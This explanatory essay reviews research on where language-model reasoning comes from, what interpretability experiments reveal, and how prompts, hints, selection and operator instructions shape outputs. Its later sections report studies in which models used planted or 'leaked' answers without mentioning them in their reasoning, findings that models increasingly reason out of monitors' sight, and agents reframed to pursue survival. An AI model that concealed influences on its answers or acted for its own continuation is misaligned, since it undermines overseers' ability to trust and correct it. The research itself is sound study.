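These MATH-500 scores are low because the midtraining was a tenth of its normal length. A model trained on the original text, when it had to factor ab + 5b + 2a + 10 after the word "Chicken", made up a puzzle about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited text began "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and reached the right answer, (a + 5)(b + 2). It still used "chicken" normally in other contexts. When the researchers repeated the edit on the full 100 billion tokens, the model scored 76.9% with "Chicken", compared with 18.2% for a model trained on the unedited text.

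"Okay" still had its effect after the first edit, probably because the model had learned the association before midtraining. The effect disappeared when "Okay" was used to introduce short questions instead. Given the same factoring problem and the opening "Okay", the last model wrote an unrelated question about solving an equation, answered it and stopped.

An instruction in the prompt can acquire its effect in the same way. Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the 10 billion tokens. Before the edit, the model scored 6% on MATH-500 with "Think duck duck goose" and 12% with "Think step by step". After it, the scores were 17% with "Think duck duck goose" and 15% with "Think step by step". The usual instruction may therefore work more because of the kind of text that followed those words in training than because the model follows their meaning.

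This is unusually good causal evidence, because the researchers changed the training data and kept the starting weights, the order of the text and the random seed the same. They also reproduced the effect in SmolLM3, another open model, where reasoning examples made up only 0.55% of the training text. But the experiments explain what triggers the reasoning, not how the model reasons. The word "chicken" doesn't tell the model how to factor an expression, so it still needed some way of doing the algebra, which could be a general method or a familiar template.

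The result is also weak evidence about where this style of reasoning first came from. Other models write the synthetic examples used in training. If those models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, Olmo may have acquired the ability by imitating their examples. Reinforcement learning would then appear only to bring out the ability in Olmo, even though it had created that ability in the other models.

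### The decisions that matter on hard problems

Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried the same kind of opening on their 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on single attempts from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the trained model habitually began with "Alright". Making the base model start with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%, only about 35% of the full gain.

To find it, they ran the two models side by side and compared their most likely next tokens at every step. If the tokens matched, the base model sampled the next token as usual. If they differed, the response used the trained model's token. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

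Very few of the borrowed tokens were words like "Wait", which people often take as a sign that a model is checking its work. In 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens changed ordinary wording, and under 3% were opening words, pauses such as "Wait" or the prefix "Re". Inserting "Wait" wherever a new section header followed a formula cut the base model's accuracy to 4.5%. The trained model also used the word often, but in places where a check was useful.

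They also tested whether reinforcement learning only exaggerates the base model's existing preferences. Power sampling exaggerates those preferences directly by drawing responses in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500 for three pairs of models, and gave no consistent improvement on AIME. Exaggeration alone therefore explains the effect of the training poorly, at least when tested with this method and a limit of 8,192 tokens per response.

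Four percent of a response averaging about 6,200 tokens is some 250 choices by the trained model, and each choice affects all the text that follows. A grandmaster who overruled a club player on one move in 25 could win many games that the club player would have lost, but those wins would not show that the club player already knew how to win them. When the researchers instead used the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%, so the better choices came from the trained model.

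The mixture of the two models complicates the argument from large k as well. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. The trained model's responses varied much less. In 16 attempts at a problem, it produced an average of 3.2 different openings, compared with 15.6 for the base model and 9.7 for the mixture. A trained model may therefore lose some of its advantage at large k because it repeats itself rather than because it lacks new skill. Zhang, Lu and colleagues don't claim to have shown this, and they say their results can't establish whether reinforcement learning creates solutions that were unavailable to the base model.

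### New steps in an artificial language

Knowing everything in a model's earlier training helps to show that a method is new. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe made this possible by inventing a language of 20 letters. Its rules let certain strings shrink to a single letter or a letter expand into a string. If "ae" can shrink to "c" and "bc" can shrink to "a", then "bae" shrinks first to "bc" and then to "a".

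They trained a small model from scratch on chains of such steps, always one rule at a time. During reinforcement learning, the model then received a long string and had to reduce it to a given letter within 256 tokens. It earned a reward if it used the right format and ended on the right letter, whether or not the steps in between obeyed the rules.

At difficulty 1, a solution with one rule per step fits within the limit. Each further level needs one step too many, then two, and so on, so the model has to find a shortcut. The base model's pass@1024, on 16 problems at each level, was as follows:

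| Difficulty | Base model, pass@1024 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 18.75% |
| 3 | 6.25% |
| 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 0% |

After reinforcement learning, the model solved some problems at difficulty levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, although it had practised only on levels 1 to 3. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check how it did this. The model had begun to combine steps, such as going from "bae" to "a" in one move. The result is valid, but no such move appeared in its pretraining. These combined moves became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook single steps at around 12,500. By the end, most of them were repeats of combinations it had found earlier, so the model had built up a stock of shortcuts that it could use on new problems.

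Abdulsalam and colleagues compared this with rejection fine-tuning, which keeps a model's successful attempts and trains it to imitate them. That method improved results faster at first, then levelled off, and the model made many illegal moves. The reason lies in how each method uses failures. Suppose that n of G attempts at one problem succeed, and that a certain move appears in a of the successes and b of the failures. The reinforcement learning method they used makes the move more or less likely roughly according to the sign of

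a/n − b/(G − n).

Two of four attempts might succeed, with an illegal move appearing in one success and both failures. The share of successes containing the move minus the share of failures containing it is then 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so reinforcement learning discourages the move. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the successful attempts, so it trains the model to copy the illegal move too.

Pretraining still mattered. Models learned to combine steps sooner and more often if their pretraining text had contained long runs of shrinking steps. A control model was pretrained on about as many shrinking steps, but with fewer in a row, and it learned far fewer combinations. So reinforcement learning built the new moves from parts that pretraining had supplied.

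This is the strongest evidence here that rewards can produce a method a model didn't have. It also shows why "was it already there?" may have no single answer, since a base model may be able to take every step of a solution but almost never complete the whole. If a solution has ten steps and the base model takes each with probability 0.1, the chance of completing it is one in ten billion, so no realistic amount of sampling would find it. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the chance becomes 35%.

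The harder problems are out of reach mainly because of the 256-token limit, which restricts what the test can show. With more tokens, the base model might have solved some of them one rule at a time. In training, the model learned to do familiar work in fewer steps, which is a real but narrow skill.

A second experiment used Qwen3-4B and circuits of logic gates. Abdulsalam and colleagues gave the gates meaningless names, so that the model couldn't recognise them, and taught it to remove one gate at a time. After reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four levels of difficulty. Before, it had rarely solved any of these even with 1,024 attempts. It had learned, for example, that X XOR (Y XOR Y) is just X, because Y XOR Y is always false. It applied this rule correctly in all 20 circuits where the rule was relevant, with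 different variables each time.

The model also extended the idea to a related case that the training had never required, X OR (Y XOR Y), and got it right in seven of nine circuits. But it did not apply the rule that (X AND Y) OR X equals X in any of the 11 circuits where it would have helped. This rule is a standard law of logic that was very likely in Qwen's pretraining data. If the model had only matched the new names to logic it already knew, one would expect it to use this law too. The failure is therefore some evidence that it learned a particular kind of shortcut during reinforcement learning.

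### When each result holds

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differ in what the base model had already been trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied this deliberately in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They trained models with 100 million weights on artificial word problems that required 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems from one of four ranges, the easiest with 7 to 10 operations and the hardest with 17 to 20. An answer counted as correct only if every step was also right, which rules out lucky guesses.

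On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning made single attempts succeed more often but never raised pass@128, whichever range the model had practised on. Yang Yue and colleagues had reported the same result. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42% if the model had practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Zhang, Neubig and Yue call this range the model's edge of competence, because the base model could sometimes solve these problems but often failed. Practising on them also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost never succeeded.

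They conclude that reinforcement learning adds ability when pretraining has covered the task only lightly, leaving something to learn, and the practice problems are hard but not impossible for the model. Otherwise it mostly makes the model more reliable at what it can already do.

The formula from the rewrite experiment helps explain the second condition. It compares successes with failures, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt has the same result. With 16 attempts and a 2% chance of success on each, the chance of at least one success and one failure is about 28%. If the chance of either success or failure is only 0.01%, the attempts include both results in only about one in 600 problems. A model can still work up to very hard problems in stages, as the rewrite model did when it found shortcuts at the lower levels and used them at the higher ones.

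Pretraining covers the material in most standard mathematics tests well. Base models such as Olmo and Qwen were trained on a great deal of school and competition mathematics, so it makes sense that a two-token opening could recover the whole gain on MATH-500. AIME problems are closer to the limit for models of this size, and the opening raised scores less than reinforcement learning did in both Olmo and Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-14B is an exception, scoring 30.0% on AIME 2024 with its opening and 26.6% after reinforcement learning, but that training used only 300 steps on easier problems.

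A model needs some prior knowledge for reinforcement learning to build on. In a further experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested whether a model could transfer its arithmetic from one setting to another, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. They pretrained it on long problems in one setting and varied how many very short problems it saw in the other, then applied reinforcement learning to both. When the second setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining text, the model failed to transfer its skill. At 1%, it learned to solve even problems with 20 operations in that setting, although its pretraining examples there had only two.

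## What the model's internal computation shows

A model can reach the same answer by recalling it or by calculating it, but the two processes should look different inside the network. In the example of the baker who fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 100, the answer is 68. To calculate it, a model first needs to work out that the baker made 168 rolls, a step that recall doesn't require. Researchers can look for the 168 in the model's activations, the numbers the network recomputes for each text it processes.

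Researchers can train a probe, a small separate model, to read a piece of information from the activations. They can also use an intervention, changing the activations to see how the answer changes. If a probe can read 168, the information is there, but the model may not use it. The probe may even have learned to calculate 168 from 14 and 12. If researchers replace the 168 with 180 and the model answers 80, the value they changed evidently feeds into the answer.

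McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, needed both methods. They trained separate networks to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's activations at its final full stop. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", these networks recovered every word in the right order for all seven language models tested. The activations at the full stop therefore contained the whole sentence, but this did not show that the language models used that information, because separate networks had extracted it.

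Interventions can mislead too, because a large enough change will disrupt almost any answer. In the better experiments, researchers predict which new answer should appear, or compare the change with an equally large one elsewhere in the network.

### From Dallas to Sacramento

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could give the same answer by recalling a similar sentence it had memorised, or by first identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital.

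The researchers first built a stand-in for the model, because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. The stand-in replaces the neurons with 30 million "features", each of which is seldom active and often matches a recognisable concept. The researchers then traced which features made others more active on this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. Together, the Texas features and this group led to "Austin".

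This described only the stand-in, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the group of features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with a word that wasn't a capital.

The researchers then replaced the intermediate result, Texas, with California. They identified the features that represented California by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in the original sentence, Claude answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain this answer.

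This is strong evidence of a two-step procedure, although each step recalls a stored fact. Lindsey and colleagues also found a more direct association operating alongside the two steps, so even this short answer drew on both.

The researchers found a similar hidden step when Claude wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Replacing them with a feature for "green" changed the likely last word of the second line, but only if the researchers made the change at the line break. So a model that writes one token at a time can still choose a rhyme in advance. The researchers found such features in about half the poems they examined.

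Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, it captures only a small part of the computation and doesn't explain why attention moves information between particular tokens. The Dallas case shows that a commercial model can work through an unwritten intermediate step, but not how often models do so.

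### Rules that apply to any word

The Dallas question depends on facts about the world, so it is hard to rule out memory. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using randomly chosen words. Each prompt had two examples of a pattern, either ABA ("cup moon cup") or ABB ("cup moon moon"), followed by two new words, and the model had to complete the pattern. Llama3-70B was right 95% of the time, compared with 50% for picking one of the two new words at random.

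To find out how it did this, they compared prompts such as "cup moon cup" and "moon cup cup". Both end in the same word, but "cup" plays the role of A in the first and B in the second. If the researchers copy activations from the second prompt into the first and the answer changes from A to B, those activations must carry the role rather than the word. They measured the effect as

s = [f*(B) − f*(A)] − [f(B) − f(A)],

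where f is the score the model gives to each possible next word before the change, and f* is the score after it.

Three groups of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, had the predicted effects. Heads in the early layers turned words into roles, heads in the middle layers predicted which role came next, and heads in the later layers retrieved the word that filled it. When Yang and colleagues disabled the heads with the largest effects, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. As a control, they disabled heads in the same layers starting with the least important, and had to disable almost all of them to do as much damage.

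The heads that predicted roles were mostly different from those that do ordinary induction, which would not work here because the last two words have no earlier copy to follow. But the roles were not perfectly abstract, because the activations also kept some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on the subject matter when only the logic should count.

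In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied what makes a network learn such a mechanism by training small networks from scratch on the same two patterns. They then swapped the internal representation of one rule for that of the other and counted how often the answer changed to match. Networks trained with a vocabulary of 100 words could complete new examples with about 95% accuracy, but the swap changed only 5% of their answers. In networks trained with 500 words or more, it changed nearly all of them. Two networks could therefore do about equally well on an ordinary test even if only one relied on an abstract rule.

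More varied training data greatly increased the share of answers that changed. With the vocabulary still at 100 words, training on ten rules instead of two raised it from 5% to 95%. Longer training also helped to some extent, since the share eventually rose sharply in networks with small vocabularies if training continued long after they had become accurate. In another experiment, Li and Webb made some words appear only as A or only as B during training. The share of answers that changed fell from 98% with no such words to almost zero when every word had a fixed role, though accuracy on familiar data stayed near the maximum throughout. They measured these changes on prompts that reversed the words' usual roles, so the figures describe how the networks handled unfamiliar material.

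The network's design mattered much less. Even a simple network without attention developed a representation of the rule, which the swap could change every time. This suggests that training is more likely to produce a general ability when shortcuts don't work. However, these networks had fewer than 100 million weights. Only the first of Llama3-70B's three mechanisms appeared in them, and they applied the rule in a different way.

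### Concepts built from examples

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1 70B on a task closer to ordinary language. The model read one or more descriptions, each paired with the matching word, and then had to supply the word for a new description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Its accuracy rose from 75% with one example to 88% with 24.

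In the middle and later layers, they found a set of directions in the activations along which the model arranged concepts in a consistent way. They called this the conceptual subspace. To test whether the model used it, they corrupted part of the prompt and then restored the original activations in the subspace alone. They measured recovery as

(log p_restored − log p_corrupted) / (log p_original − log p_corrupted),

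where p is the probability of the correct word. At the best layer, recovery was 91% after they corrupted the descriptions in the examples, 88% after they corrupted the words in the examples, and 98% after they corrupted the new description. Restoring a random subspace of the same size recovered much less.

These percentages are on a logarithmic scale, so they slightly overstate how much of the probability is recovered. If corruption lowers the probability of "moon" from 0.80 to 0.01, a 91% recovery raises it to about 0.54.

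Xu and colleagues also took the shift between two concepts from one prompt and applied it in a prompt with different examples. It moved the model towards the expected new word almost as well as a shift from the same prompt did, so the arrangement is not tied to particular examples. But removing the subspace only lowered performance and did not destroy it, so the model must have other ways to reach the answer. The task also relies heavily on stored knowledge, since naming the moon from a description requires knowing what the moon is. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a model organises and uses what it knows than of long deduction.

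### Symbols as an approximation

Tom McCoy, a linguist at Yale, and his colleagues offer a broader account of what these structures are. Logic, grammar and computer code all depend on how symbols are arranged. Neural networks work with lists of numbers, and simply adding up the lists for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" would give the same total for "dogs chase cats". McCoy and colleagues propose that networks solve this by combining each item with its role, roughly as

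E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

Here f is the list of numbers for an item such as "cats", and r is the list for a role such as subject. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. The sum adds the results for every pair of item and role, and W and b convert the total to the form the network uses.

They fitted this formula to GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. Then, at every layer, they replaced the model's activations for the input with the formula's output. Accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of the original on every task.

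The formula also predicts how to edit a single part of the input. In the problem −2 + 3 × −4, the researchers subtracted the numbers for "3 in this position" and added those for "8 in this position". The model should then answer −34 instead of −14, and such edits worked 97.8% of the time. They also moved an adjective, so the model treated "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

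McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks learn symbolic structure from data, but only approximately. Part of their evidence is that about a tenth of the edits failed. A separate network also reconstructed 96% of complex sentences from the formula's clean version of the activations, but only 71% from the real activations in a middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b. Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) reports McCoy's comparison with a pointillist painting, in which patterns appear only from a distance.

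On this view, statistical learning can produce symbolic reasoning, so the two aren't rival explanations. McCoy, with Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, had already argued in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) that networks now combine ideas, produce novel output and learn quickly, abilities that had been some of the best evidence for symbols in human minds. The newer paper adds that the structure may depend on training data from people, who use symbolic systems themselves.

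However, a model can have this structure without being able to extend it to new cases. McCoy and colleagues mention networks that had encountered the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence and often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network may develop structured representations only for combinations it has encountered. Their own test of new combinations doesn't settle this. The formula usually predicted pairs of items and roles that were withheld when fitting it much better than chance, but the language models could have learned those pairs in training.

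Other evidence suggests that language models' representations of sentences depend less on roles than people's do. Infobae's *Un estudio con resonancias cerebrales encontró que los chatbots de IA no procesan el significado como el cerebro humano* (2026) describes a study in which 30 people read 108 sentences in a brain scanner. Some sentences used the same words but swapped who did what to whom. All eight language models studied represented such pairs as more alike than people judged them to be. This is compatible with the editing experiments, since a model can use information about roles even if that information makes up a small part of its total activity.

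Models also use stored examples where one might expect them to apply a rule. The University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’* describes research by Oxford and the Allen Institute for AI, which found that models handle unfamiliar words largely by analogy with words they have stored, much as people do.

### What the written reasoning adds

A model generates its chain of thought in the same way as any other text. The chain of thought can help produce the answer, because each new token depends on the text before it, but it may not accurately describe the computation that led to the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if its description is accurate.

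A common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert prefers option C. If the model then switches to C, researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that the open model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint in only 39% of such cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test and got 74.8%, but it used more explicit hints and counted a broader range of remarks as mentions, and the model may also have changed. Because the result depends so much on the method, neither figure is a fixed property of the model. In both studies, though, at least a quarter of the influenced answers came with no mention of the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention hints significantly more often than other models do.

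An explanation that leaves out the hint is incomplete, but the model may still have reasoned. It may have used the hint to decide which option to check first and then checked it properly, or it may have started from C and written an argument to fit. Either process could produce the same text, so intervening on the activations would be a better way to tell them apart.

Reasoning can also leave no trace in the text, as when Claude internally identified Texas as the link between Dallas and Austin. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A correct answer with no working could therefore come from memory or from a long hidden computation. Telling these apart requires a great deal of computing and access to the model's activations, which outside researchers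 don't have for the strongest commercial models. McCoy and colleagues needed over 3,000 hours on specialised processors to analyse one fairly small model on six simple tasks, all far shorter than a research-level proof.

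## What users and operators put into the output

Some of what looks like a model's ability may come from the people who write its prompts. Researchers who trace the model's internal computation take those prompts as given. Users type requests and respond to the answers. Operators, who may be companies or hobbyists, set the model up and write standing instructions that users may never see. Both can change an output by framing the question, including a hint, correcting mistakes until the answer is right, or giving the model a character to play. They can also generate many outputs and show only the best.

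*Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) divides a user's influence on a conversation into a query effect and a post-selection effect. The query effect is steering, such as asking a pointed question that exposes a mistake. The post-selection effect comes from building on the replies that worked and dropping the rest. Steering changes what the model writes, so researchers can measure it by rerunning the task without it. To measure selection, they need a count of the texts that people discarded, because selection doesn't change any individual text.

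### Dividing a gain between the model and the prompts

People get better results from a better model partly because the model is more capable and partly because they learn to write better prompts. Jahani, Manning and colleagues separated these two causes for image generators in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2025). In December 2023, they asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture by writing at least ten prompts. They randomly assigned each person OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3. A neural network scored how similar the images were to the target.

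People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target and wrote prompts that were 24% longer. Several weeks later, the researchers replayed the prompts, running those written for each model on the other one as well. They could then calculate

model effect = Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)

prompting effect = Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts),

where Q is the average similarity score. The two effects add up to the total gain, because the term they share cancels. The table shows each combination's score relative to the old prompts on the old model.

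| | Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | Prompts written for DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Images from DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0020 |
| Images from DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 | +0.0164 |

The model effect was 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain of 0.0164. The prompting effect was 0.0079 (the figures are rounded), or 48%.

This split depends on the order of the changes. Changing the prompts first, while still using DALL-E 2, adds only 0.0020, which could easily be chance. Changing the model then adds 0.0144, or 88% of the total. Much of the prompting effect therefore required both the longer prompts and a model that could follow them, so it makes little sense to credit it to either one alone.

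The total gain was also modest, at about 0.19 standard deviations. Both models are now old, and the same split may not apply to text. But anyone who has kept the prompts and can still run both models can use the replay method.

The experiment also measured the operator's effect on the output. By default, OpenAI's service had GPT-4 rewrite each prompt before passing it to DALL-E 3, without showing the user. For the main comparison, Jahani and colleagues told the service not to rewrite prompts, which mostly worked. A third group used DALL-E 3 with rewriting left on, and its advantage over the DALL-E 2 group was 58% smaller than that of the main DALL-E 3 group. GPT-4 often added unwanted details or changed what the person had meant.

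### Steering a model towards a known answer

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argues that users can cue a language model much as questioners cued the horse Clever Hans. A user who knows the solution objects to wrong answers and stops after a right one. The model may only be guessing while the user unintentionally steers it to the solution.

A user can greatly improve a model's results just by saying "try again". Suppose a model solves a type of problem 20% of the time, and each attempt is independent. If the user asks for another attempt after every wrong answer, the chance of getting the right one within five attempts is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The user contributes only the decision about when to stop. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't make that decision, and will be right only 20% of the time if they accept the first reply.

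Kambhampati suggests asking whether a person or a program re-prompts the model, who certifies the final answer, and whether the new prompts add knowledge about the problem. He prefers to have a program check the answers, which at least makes the outside help explicit. In 2024 he also concluded that he had found no compelling reason to believe that language models reason or plan. Later evidence, including the interventions on models' activations, counts against that wider conclusion, but his point about steering applies equally to a model that can reason.

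In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the prompt includes the answer. They gave GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 problems from each of four collections and asked for step-by-step working. Some prompts attributed the answer to a professor, while others presented it as restricted data that someone had forgotten to delete. The table shows the results for AIME, the school mathematics contest.

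| Hint | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: mentioned the hint | Gemini: correct | Gemini: mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | – | 68.5% | – |
| Professor's answer | 47.9% | 4.2% | 94.4% | 0% |
| "Leaked" answer | 70.8% | 3.1% | 92.5% | 5.7% |
| Professor's answer as a short calculation | 25.5% | 14.3% | 75.3% | 78.1% |
| Professor's answer, but wrong | 18.9% | 2.2% | 62.9% | 25.7% |

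Including the professor's answer in the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 30 percentage points, but only about 4% of its responses mentioned that answer. Even if every mention came from a response that the professor's answer had corrected, about six in seven of the corrected responses did not mention it. Someone who read only the working would have thought GPT-4o had solved the contest problems itself.

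GPT-4o may have been influenced by the professor's wrong answers even though its score hardly changed. It failed most of these problems anyway, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't affect the score. Gemini's accuracy had more room to fall on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, where wrong hints lowered it from 68% to 45%.

The percentages exclude responses in the wrong format, which made up more than a quarter of Gemini's responses in most of these conditions. The prompt also limited responses to steps and a final answer, which may have discouraged comments about the hint. Both models are old, and newer ones may mention hints more often. Still, the result is a good reason to rerun a task without the hint rather than look for signs of the hint in the model's reasoning.

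### The same questions with and without a user

Users who don't know the answer to a question can make a model do worse on it. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral scenarios from the MMLU exam collection. People recruited online answered some questions alone and others while chatting with GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also asked each model every question directly 50 times.

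GPT-4o's average accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than Llama's when the models were tested without users. Its lead shrank to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and to 5 points when they tried the question themselves first. Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern an ordinary benchmark assumes, in which the user enters the question almost word for word, gets an answer and submits it.

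Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which users got a question wrong with GPT-4o's help, even though GPT-4o had answered it correctly in all 50 solo attempts. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, and a wrong answer or no clear answer in the rest. Users often asked a related but different question, for example by leaving out a number that the problem needed. A model can therefore have an ability that its users fail to bring out.

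Users may also have improved some results. The researchers picked out questions that a model alone got right less than 10% of the time but that a user answered correctly with its help. GPT-4o had given the right answer in 49% of its conversations in this group, and Llama in 43%. Chang and colleagues think the users' prompts helped the models get there. The prompts may well have helped, but the researchers chose these conversations because the user answered correctly, and a model that is right 5% of the time is sometimes right without any help. Replaying each user's prompts many times would show how much was luck.

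On balance, people benefited from the models. Those who tried a question alone before using the chatbot corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. So we can't work out what the person or the model contributed from their joint score or from the model's solo score. Even a formula that combined the solo scores of people and models predicted their joint accuracy on individual questions only moderately well (a correlation of 0.55 to 0.63).

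### Choosing the best of many drafts

A user can make a model look better without influencing a word of its text. Suppose one output in 100 looks remarkable. Someone who generates 200 drafts will get at least one remarkable draft with probability

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87,

and will get two on average. If that person publishes only a remarkable draft, readers may assume that the model usually writes this well.

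The calculation is the same as for pass@k, except that a person replaces the automatic check. People who post a model's poem online also seldom say how many others they deleted, whereas researchers who report pass@k state how many attempts they allowed.

Choosing one draft out of 200 conveys at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of information, less than one 8-bit character of text, so the chooser clearly didn't write the poem. But recognising a good poem is part of what we normally mean by creative ability, and the published draft is no evidence that the model could have recognised it. To test this, one could ask the model to pick from the same 200 drafts. If it regularly picked the ones the person liked, the person's taste would have added little.

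Selection can happen even when nobody discards drafts on purpose. If 1,000 people each generate one story and only the ten or so who are impressed share theirs, each of them can truthfully say that the story was a first attempt. Readers who never see the other 990 will still overestimate how well the model usually writes.

### Characters and standing instructions

An operator's standing instructions can affect every reply. This matters most for agents, which are models run in software that lets them act repeatedly without a new request each time. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about 12 weeks to see whether they would behave like living things. The agents had a budget to survive on and could post messages, write code and edit some of their own instructions.

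OpenClaw, the software the researchers used, described the model as a personal assistant and told it that it had no independent goals, including self-preservation. In late April 2026, the researchers removed the clause about goals and described the agents as artificial life living in the real world. They also relabelled the agents' records of past conversations, changing "Assistant" to "Self" and "User" to "Other". The agents then sent far more messages when they had no recent message to respond to. One agent collected its essays into a book called *Living AI* and sold a copy for $5.

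Masumori and colleagues say they can't cleanly separate emergence from the effects of the new framing. They also made several other changes during the run and had no comparison group, so they can't say how much the framing contributed. Running copies of the same agents with the original instructions would have given them a comparison. Someone reading the agents' posts about survival wouldn't know that the operators had deleted an instruction not to pursue it.

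### Machine religion on Moltbook

The same question arose on a much larger scale in late January 2026, when Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only, opened. Most agents ran on OpenClaw, which has a feature called the heartbeat that wakes an agent at set intervals. Within days, agents appeared to be discussing their own consciousness, writing manifestos against humanity and inventing a secret language. They also seemed to have founded a religion, Crustafarianism, based on crustaceans and how they moult. Screenshots spread around the world, and Elon Musk called the forum "the very early stages of the singularity".

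In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) recounts how investigators soon undermined these claims. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open and that about 17,000 human accounts controlled its claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that people could use the exposed system to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist.

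These findings showed that people could have written the posts, but not how many they wrote. Li tried to estimate this from the timing of 226,938 posts made over 14 days. An agent that posts on its heartbeat should do so at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it will do so at odd times. Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation,

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / mean interval.

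For example, intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a CoV of about 0.2. Intervals of 6, 12 and 6 minutes followed by one of 15.6 hours have the same mean but a CoV of about 1.7. Li treated agents with a CoV below 0.5 as leaning towards autonomy and those with a CoV above 1 as influenced by people.

Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents met the minimum of five posts. Of these, 15.3% leaned towards autonomy, 54.8% appeared to be influenced by people, and 29.9% fell in between.

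A security breach led to a natural experiment when Moltbook shut down for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and takes this as confirmation that irregular timing indicates human involvement.

Li also looked for the first post on each of six viral themes and compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown.

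| Theme | Timing of the first agent to post on it | Fall in its share of posts after the restart | Li's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | People |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | People |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | People |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold | People |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | The platform's suggestions |
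| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

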